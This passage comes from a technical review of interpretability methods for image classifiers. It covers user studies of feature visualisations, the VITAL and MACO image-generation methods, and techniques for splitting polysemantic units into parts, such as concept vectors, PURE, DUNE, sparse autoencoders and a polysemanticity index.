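In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other channels, accuracy was 72 per cent with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs in the same condition. When participants saw only one highly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were only slightly better for channels that looked especially easy to interpret than for random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. This gives some reassurance that published examples are at least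 partly representative.

Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in most layers, including late ones. But the first experiment used only five channels per layer, or 50 judgements per layer for each type of guide. At an accuracy of 82 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the study is too small to establish how well people interpret the images of the last block.

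Borowski and colleagues also looked at which channels were hard. The easy ones seemed to have clear shapes or parts of objects in their images. The difficult ones had very diverse images, features that matched no human concept, or conflicting clues about which similarity mattered. Multifaceted and polysemantic units should cause this kind of difficulty. The images were also optimised for the whole channel's average response, which favours repeated fragments. Images optimised for a single position might have given better results.

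The task may favour photographs as a guide because the test images are photographs too. If a channel responds to birds and all its top photographs show birds on branches, a participant can choose the right picture by looking for a branch. Borowski and colleagues reply that predicting responses to natural images is what matters in practice. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but finding out whether the bird or the branch causes the response requires a different test.

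*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested how well participants could predict the change in a unit's activation when a patch of a photograph, such as a dog's head, was covered. Participants were right 68 per cent of the time with optimised images as a guide, against 60 per cent with no guide. Other guides, including simple ones, helped about as much, even though optimised images are supposed to be better at isolating causes.

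The images helped, but they removed only about a fifth of the errors that people made without them. They may still contain better causal information than photographs. For example, a picture with feathers and no branch may contain information that most people fail to use, perhaps because the feathers are hard to recognise. For a researcher who interprets the pictures by eye, however, it makes little practical difference whether the information is missing or just goes unused.

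Geirhos and colleagues mention two further studies that point in the same direction. By their account, people often struggled to make sense of the images in a 2020 study by Gale and colleagues, which asked whether hidden layers contain any "object detectors". A later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel is titled *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*. If that is right, the problem will not disappear as networks grow.

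Geirhos and colleagues used data from the later study to test whether simpler functions are easier to interpret, as their theorem suggests. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started optimisation from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first steps. Units whose gradient changed direction less were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and the interpretability score. A measure of how straight the whole path was showed no such relation, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

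### MACO, VITAL and the measures of a better image

Many recent methods try to make the images easier for people to read. Görgün and colleagues compared their own, VITAL (2025), which matches activations to those of reference photographs, with the Fourier method, MACO (2023) and DeepInversion, which maximises a class logit and also uses statistics of the network's features. They made images for ResNet-50's class units and obtained these results:

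| Images | ResNet-50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class | Distance from photographs (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images, here taken from ResNet-50's penultimate layer. A lower number means greater similarity. VITAL optimises images to match such features directly, so a low number is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked.

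The first column is also hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. ResNet-50 classified MACO's image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Görgün and colleagues attribute such errors to irrelevant features. But maximising one logit does not hold down the logits of similar classes, as CaffeNet's grocery store images showed. A picture full of white fur could faithfully show what raises the Maltese logit and still raise the silky terrier logit more. The coral reef prediction is harder to explain this way and may reflect repeated texture.

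CLIP is usefully a separate network, but it measures how recognisable an image is. On one vision transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images and 64.8 per cent of real photographs that the transformer had classified correctly. VITAL's images were evidently clearer examples of their classes than many photographs, which makes them good illustrations but is not evidence that they show what the transformer's class units respond to.

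Images that look clear to people can also score poorly on these measures. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels than at 224 by 224. Yet ResNet-50 assigned only 2.1 per cent of the larger images to the intended class, and CLIP only 1.6 per cent.

For hidden channels, Görgün and colleagues compared the optimised images with the 50 photographs that activated each channel most strongly. Across 90 channels, VITAL images activated the channel more strongly than a photograph in about 56 per cent of comparisons, Fourier images in 31 per cent and MACO images in 26 per cent. The low figures for Fourier and MACO are surprising, because those methods maximise activation and VITAL does not. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, found that optimised images usually activated units of another ResNet-50 layer far more strongly than any photograph. One possible reason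 for the low figures is that Görgün and colleagues optimised enlarged crops of the Fourier and MACO images, typically about a quarter of the image in size, but tested the whole image. The results may therefore depend as much on these settings as on the methods.

### Two user studies of VITAL

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well class images fitted a given word and how well images for hidden channels fitted the photographs that activated those channels most, and to describe class images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the free descriptions, its median similarity between the participants' words and the class name was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical.

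The ratings for hidden channels are the least informative about faithfulness. VITAL builds its images from the photographs that most strongly activate a channel, and participants rated the images by their resemblance to such photographs. A method that copied those photographs and ignored the channel's weights would get very high ratings.

A second study, with 42 participants, followed the protocol of Zimmermann's experiment. For nine hidden channels of ResNet-50, participants gave 126 answers per method, of which 120 were correct with VITAL (95.2 per cent), 112 with MACO (88.9 per cent) and 110 with the Fourier method (87.3 per cent). If the answers were independent, the difference between VITAL and MACO would be borderline statistically significant. For four class units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 per cent, and MACO reached 92.9 per cent.

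This is better evidence than the ratings, because the task depends on how the unit responds and not on how the image looks. All the scores are much higher than Zimmermann's 68 per cent, even for the older Fourier method, so the questions were probably easier. Because nearly everyone answered correctly, a better method had little room to score higher.

### Coherence from the photographs

The version of VITAL used determines whether the clarity of its images comes from the unit. In the standard version for ResNet-50's class units, the program compares activations in five blocks of the network and adds two small penalties against noise. The objective does not include the class logit, so the class affects the image only through the choice of reference photographs. Changing all the weights of the class unit would therefore leave its VITAL image the same.

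Such an image shows what photographs of a class have in common, to the extent that the network's features capture it. We cannot use it to choose between the assembly and boundary readings of a class unit, because it does not depend on how the unit weights those features. If most husky photographs contain snow, the image may show it too, even if the husky unit's weight on snow is zero.

Görgün and colleagues tested how the reference photographs affect the optimised images by adding photographs from other classes to the set of 50. With 20 added, the share of optimised images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, while ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class. The class units were the same, so the added photographs alone caused the loss of clarity, which could not be detected from the network's own predictions.

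Another version of VITAL takes account of the unit by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation, before it compares the image with the photographs. Görgün and colleagues use this version for hidden channels, where a channel for beaks might otherwise produce an image with grass. For the class unit for "agaric", a type of mushroom, this version produced an image that concentrated on the cap and its colour, while the standard version also showed other parts, such as the stem.

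In this case the more complete image is less faithful. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between images that people understand and images that reflect the network's exact reasoning. The complete mushroom is not good evidence for the assembly reading, because its completeness came from the photographs. The cap alone fits the boundary reading better, if the relevance scores are right. Photographs of caps without stems, and of stems without caps, would test this independently.

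MACO starts from much less information about real images, so it cannot supply a missing stem. But it fixes the strength of each frequency, so the image must contain a typical amount of coarse and fine contrast even if the unit needs very little of either. MACO hides part of this surplus contrast by making areas that mattered little during optimisation transparent. The remaining picture can look more selective than the optimisation was.

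### Realism can hide a mixture or create one

A prior that favours realistic images makes unusual combinations less likely, even those that activate the unit most strongly. In the ideal objective of Zhou and colleagues, a(x) + (1/β) log p(x), a larger β means a weaker prior. An unusual image scores lower than a typical one when its gain in activation, a(x), is smaller than its loss in log p(x) divided by β.

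The constructed car unit that computes √F + √R, for example, gives 2 for four front views and 2.83 for two front and two rear views. If mixed scenes are 1,000 times rarer than scenes with four front views, the mixture loses (1/β) × 6.9 through the prior and gains 0.83 in activation, so it scores higher only if β is greater than about 8.3. With a smaller β, the prior is stronger and the best image shows only front views. A researcher who saw only this realistic image would not learn that the unit responds more strongly to a mixture.

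For a unit that computes F + R, mixing the two views gives no advantage in activation, so even a weak prior removes the mixture. The realistic image then represents the unit better, because the unit responds to either view alone. We therefore can't tell from a clean image whether the unit preferred a mixture that the prior removed or never preferred one. Measuring the unit's response to each part alone and to both together can distinguish these cases.

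VITAL can also make the opposite error and blend separate things into one image, because it averages the sorted activations over all the reference photographs before matching them. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and half of its reference photographs show a cat and half a car. If the cat channel's highest value is 1 for the cats and 0 for the cars, its average is 0.5. The car channel's average is also 0.5, with the values reversed. The image that matches these averages contains both things at half strength, which no photograph in the set does. Görgün and colleagues avoid this for their mixed channels by first clustering 1,000 image patches and then making a separate image for each cluster. Whether the result is a mixture or several clean images then depends on the clustering.

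One can see the prior's influence more directly by repeating a run with the prior at several strengths and recording the unit's activation each time, without the prior's contribution. If a single clear object replaces a mixture and the activation stays the same, the mixture was not necessary for that activation. If the activation falls sharply, the clearer image lacks something the unit responds to.

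## Splitting a mixed unit into parts

Pictures of a mixed unit may be confusing because the unit is the wrong thing to visualise. A network's features can be directions across many units of a layer, or separate streams of input that meet in one unit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares units to letters of the alphabet, because we learn less about English from letters than from the words they form.

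If this is right, the choice between the assembly and boundary readings has to be made separately for each part of a mixed unit. One channel of ResNet-50, for example, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its clock part might need digits in a row, as the assembly reading predicts, while its cauliflower part might respond to any patch of pale, lumpy texture. An image optimised for the whole channel would show fragments of both, but those fragments would not be evidence against the assembly reading of the clock part. It therefore makes sense to separate the parts before testing each one.

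### Grouping photographs by the layer's response

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. They worked on a layer of 2,048 channels near the end of Inception V3:

1. Pass 130 random photographs from each ImageNet class through the network, average each channel over all positions, and keep the 100 photographs that activate the chosen unit most.
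2. Measure the distances between the activation vectors of these photographs, and merge neighbouring groups until all remaining groups are further apart than a set threshold. This gives the number of groups.
3. Run k-means with that number, then discard outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs.
4. Average the vectors in each group and scale the result to length 1.

The result is a concept vector, a direction in the layer that activation maximisation can use as its target. Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the image optimised for the unit itself was unreadable. The apple direction produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports direction produced large green areas like playing fields. In a small test, all eight participants could pick out the photograph that came from a different group.

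These pictures are clearer, but they show concept vectors rather than unit 35 itself, which supplies only one of each vector's 2,048 entries. As with VITAL, the photographs may add content that the unit ignores. A suitable control would be an apple direction computed from photographs that hardly activate the unit. The groups also leave out almost half of the unit's 100 photographs, since only 52 remained after the third step.

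### Grouping photographs by what drives the unit

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, avoid this problem by clustering the inputs to the unit instead. They assume that each feature reaches the unit through its own circuit, meaning its own set of earlier units and connections. For each of the 100 photographs that most activate unit k, they estimate the contribution of every unit i in the layer below:

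Rᵢ = Aᵢ ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here A is an activation, and the product is the same estimate that faceted feature visualisation uses. K-means then groups the photographs by their lists of contributions, and each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, without any change to the network. To classify a new photograph, one computes its contributions and finds the nearest cluster.

The advantage is clearest for a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the photographs that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change activations across the whole layer, so comparing those activations separates the photographs. Dreyer and colleagues' method keeps them together because the aeroplanes and boats contribute little to this unit.

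They tested units in the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. To judge the clusters, they cropped each photograph to the region relevant to the unit and compared the crops with CLIP. Clustering by contributions gave visually purer groups than clustering by activations in all three networks, for every number of clusters from two to five. It separated lipstick from boars in one unit and printed letters from orcas in another.

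CLIP is an imperfect measure of this, as unit 271 of the ResNet-50 shows. The unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in dogs' ears and in toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, while the contributions put them close together. Separating them would give visually purer groups but would wrongly split a single feature.

### Rewiring the network

Virtual units sort photographs but provide no new target for activation maximisation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* provides one by dividing a channel's incoming weights. Its main example is channel 1660 in the last block of a ResNet-50, the one that responds to clocks and cauliflowers. For these two classes, the average contributions from the layer below had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the paper's 0.5 threshold for polysemantic channels.

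The method makes three copies of the channel. The first keeps the inputs that matter mainly for clocks, the second keeps those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and both keep the inputs that clocks and cauliflowers share. Adding these two copies counts the shared inputs twice, so the network subtracts a third copy that has only the shared inputs, which makes the total equal to the original channel.

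MACO's image for the original channel contained both cauliflower patterns and pieces of clocks. The images for the two main copies were more distinct, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image, perhaps because the copies shared inputs. Across all the polysemantic channels the method found in this layer, the activation of the copy for the first class was 114 per cent of the original on photographs of that class and −9 per cent on photographs of the second. For the second class's copy, the figures were 125 per cent on photographs of its own class and −21 per cent on photographs of the first.

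This method needs class labels. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do without them:

1. Collect the image positions that activate the unit most.
2. For each position, multiply every input from the layer below by its weight, which gives the input's exact contribution, and scale the list of contributions to length 1.
3. Group these lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and chooses their number itself.
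4. Create one subunit per cluster. If an input matters much more for some clusters than for the rest, their subunits share its weight. Otherwise all the subunits get an equal share.

For every input j, the weights of the subunits add up to the original:

Σ_c wⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾ = Wⱼ

The biases add up in the same way, so the subunits' values sum to exactly the unit's value before its rectifier. Bağcı and colleagues' main tests used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks. A classifier on top of DINOv2 scored 84.3 per cent on ImageNet both before and after the split.

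Splitting a unit cannot change accuracy, because the subunits add up to the original by construction. A random division of the weights would also preserve accuracy, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the parts are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues measured how similar the top 100 images for each part were in the network's own representation. The average similarity was 64.9 per cent for their subunits, 36.2 per cent for the original units and 56.9 per cent for the best competing method. This measure may favour a method that clusters the network's own signals. In a more independent test, three vision-language models chose which of two sets of nine images was more coherent. The subunits won 66.9 per cent of their comparisons and the original units 42.8 per cent, but an older matrix factorisation method won 78.1 per cent.

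An image optimised for a subunit also needs to be tested on the original unit. If an image gives one subunit a value of 3 and another −4, the sum is −1, which a rectifier turns into zero. The image then strongly activates the first subunit but doesn't activate the whole unit. Negative parts do occur, such as the −9 and −21 per cent.

### Clocks, cauliflowers and peppers

The two kinds of image that activate channel 1660 do so through largely different inputs. Whether they are two features also depends on how the channel affects the class logits. The channel's average over the image is a single number, so a clock and a cauliflower that produce the same average have the same effect on each logit through this channel. Any difference between them can only appear in which photographs depend on which input.

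Suppose that the channel adds up digits and florets and has a weight of 1 for both classes. Another unit detects a plastic casing, with a weight of 1 for "digital clock" and −1 for "cauliflower". A unit for leaves has the opposite weights. The clock photograph contains digits of strength 2 and a casing of strength 1, and the cauliflower photograph contains florets of strength 2 and leaves of strength 1. We can then disconnect one input of the channel at a time:

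| Connection | Clock photograph: clock logit | Clock photograph: cauliflower logit | Cauliflower photograph: clock logit | Cauliflower photograph: cauliflower logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Digits disconnected | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Florets disconnected | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Disconnecting the digits weakens the evidence for the clock in the clock photograph and leaves the evidence for the cauliflower in the cauliflower photograph unchanged. Disconnecting the florets weakens only the evidence for the cauliflower, so the digits and florets are two features that share a channel.

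In the clock photograph, the clock leads the cauliflower by 2 in every row, so the channel is like the head in the husky example, which did not separate the husky from the wolf. Saying that the channel distinguishes clocks and cauliflowers from everything else would fit the boundary reading, but it describes two unrelated features sharing one output.

Suppose one of the channel's inputs responds to whole peppers and the other to sliced peppers, and the channel has a large weight only for "bell pepper". Disconnecting either input lowers the "bell pepper" logit on photographs of the kind of pepper that input responds to. The network then treats whole and sliced peppers as two facets of one category, although the channel receives them through separate inputs.

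Combining the two tests gives four cases:

| | Both kinds of image support the same classes | They support different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | One category with two facets | Two features sharing a unit |
| The same inputs | One feature | One feature that several classes use |

The triangles in dogs' ears and windmills probably belong in the bottom right cell. A detector that Carter and colleagues found in InceptionV1 may belong there too. It seems to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark", and when they pasted in a larger one, it changed to "baseball".

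They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class for about two in five photographs, or one in two with the best patch size and corner. The baseball result fits the boundary reading of the shark's class unit, because a cue resembling part of a shark raised the unit's logit when no shark was present. The detector itself could still require stitches or teeth in a certain arrangement.

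### Combinations that occur together

The baseball patch came from an activation atlas, which Carter and colleagues designed to show which combinations of units real photographs activate. They passed a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They then used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to arrange these lists of activations on a two-dimensional map. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and optimised an image for each average. They also estimated which classes each cell supports.

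In mixed4c, a middle layer, sand and water occupy separate areas of the map, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class units, a single cell shows sand and water together. This looks like the assembly of a scene, but separate sand and water channels could also be active together at one position, because each position in mixed5b draws on a larger part of the photograph. Testing individual channels on sand alone, water alone, and both together would help to distinguish these explanations.

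The atlas for the class "fireboat" is similar. In mixed4d, the evidence for this class comes from windows, cranes and water, none of which identifies a fireboat on its own. The area for windows supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat".

An atlas cannot show how a combination divides into features. Each cell is an average, and a badly chosen grid can hide a feature or blend two. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and other clustering methods in place of the grid and found the images harder to interpret. They suspected that matrix factorisation might help recover the missing structure, and newer work takes a similar approach, learning a dictionary of features for the whole layer.

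### A dictionary for a whole layer

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation vector h of a layer as a sum of a few learned directions:

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its strength in the current image and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sizes of the zᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero or close to it. The dictionary can contain more features than the layer has units, so it suits a layer in superposition. It can also find a feature spread so thinly over many units that it would never stand out among the top photographs of any one of them.

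*SALVE* applies this to the averaged last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes. Most classes had one dominant feature. An optimised image for the "golf ball" feature started as noise, developed circular shapes and ended with a dimpled texture. In a photograph from the same class, weaker features picked out the ball's surface and parts of the club. The network therefore seems to recognise golf balls by the whole object, its texture and its usual surroundings.

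Another feature responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. The researcher, Vegard Flovik, suppressed this feature by shrinking the output weights of the units it uses. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps and hardly changed for churches, which have other cues such as stained glass. Accuracy rose slightly for chain saws, and he concludes that the tower feature counts against that class.

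That would be a good example of the boundary reading, but the rise has at least two other explanations. If the network had mistaken some chain saws for petrol pumps, lowering the petrol pump logit would correct those errors. Shrinking a unit's weights also affects every other feature that uses the unit, so the tower may not have caused the rise. Removing only the tower direction from the activations of chain saw photographs would be a cleaner test.

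Unlike rewiring, a dictionary only approximates the layer. In Bağcı and colleagues' comparison, five of the seven sparse autoencoders captured between 85 and 90 per cent of the variation in the layer and lowered accuracy from 84.3 to between 81 and 83 per cent. Another lost almost nothing, but the images for its features were less alike than those for the original units. An optimised image for a dictionary feature may therefore omit what the approximation leaves out.

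### The Polysemanticity Index

Splitting every unit is laborious, so a score that picks out the mixed ones would be useful. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose one. For each channel, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, represent them with CLIP and sort them into two to five clusters. They then compute three quantities:

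- S measures how compact and well separated the clusters are.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the photographs.
- D measures how clearly a short text describes each cluster, as the gap between its best and second-best match among 1,602 prompts.

Each quantity X is compared with values μ and σ, the mean and spread that chance would produce:

X̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(X − μ)/σ))

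The index is the product ŜQ̂D̂. A channel at chance level on all three scores 0.5³, or 0.125, and the maximum is 1.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to a ResNet-50. The median score for channels in layer4, the last block, was above the 75th percentile in layer3. They conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. However, layer4 channels respond more to objects, which have names and class labels, while layer3 channels often respond to textures. A layer3 channel that mixed two unnameable textures would get low values for Q and D. The result may therefore show only that the clusters in layer4 are easier to name.

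The calibration of S also has a problem. To simulate chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the CLIP vectors together, but a rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the clusters should be as well separated as before. Yet they report that S alone perfectly distinguishes real channels from chance in layer4, a result that the procedure they describe cannot produce.

One experiment on ten high-scoring channels in layer4 replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range, while a patch from a different cluster of the same channel lowered it. Both patches came from the channel's top 50, so this difference is odd if either kind of content is enough to activate the channel. A patch may work best in the kind of scene it came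 from. That would suggest that the channel combines a patch with its context, which is closer to the assembly reading.

The index only partly separates facets of one concept from unrelated concepts. A channel whose patches all come from the bell pepper class gets a Q of zero before calibration, however different red and green peppers look. But a channel for dogs could get a high Q if its clusters match different breeds. D should correct this, and Gupta and Kumar say that it lowered the score of a channel that responds to dog faces in several poses. However, D doesn't compare the clusters with one another, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would get the same D as one for dogs and one for cars. Comparing the best descriptions of different clusters would better distinguish facets from unrelated concepts.

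### How many parts?

None of these methods can establish how many features a unit has. One unit in O'Mahony and colleagues' study responds to underwater scenes, much like CaffeNet's turtle-and-diver unit. At one distance threshold it has two parts, one for scuba divers and one for general scenes such as coral, but at a higher threshold it has only one. Similarly, channel 1660 would no longer count as polysemantic if the cosine threshold were 0.45 instead of 0.5, even though its responses to clocks and cauliflowers would be the same.

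Such choices also affect general conclusions. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the units they analysed. Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting made a large difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, and concluded that most units were fairly pure. The two studies used different networks and layers, but they also used different standards for what counts as a separate part.

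HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, but that number depends on how dense a group must be to count as a cluster. All the clustering methods also start from the examples that activate a unit most strongly, so they can miss things it responds to more weakly, such as flowers for the conv5 dog-face unit.

The corresponding choice for a dictionary is its size. In a larger dictionary, a feature for balls may split into features for golf balls, tennis balls and footballs. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this feature splitting among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change between training runs. *SALVE* also found that features changed between runs, although suppressing a class's dominant feature had much the same effect in every run.

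Repeating the split with different dictionary sizes and training runs helps show whether it reflects the network. If clocks and cauliflowers separate every time, the split probably does. If golf balls and tennis balls separate only in the largest dictionary, whether to call them two features or two facets of one feature is partly a choice about how much detail to describe.
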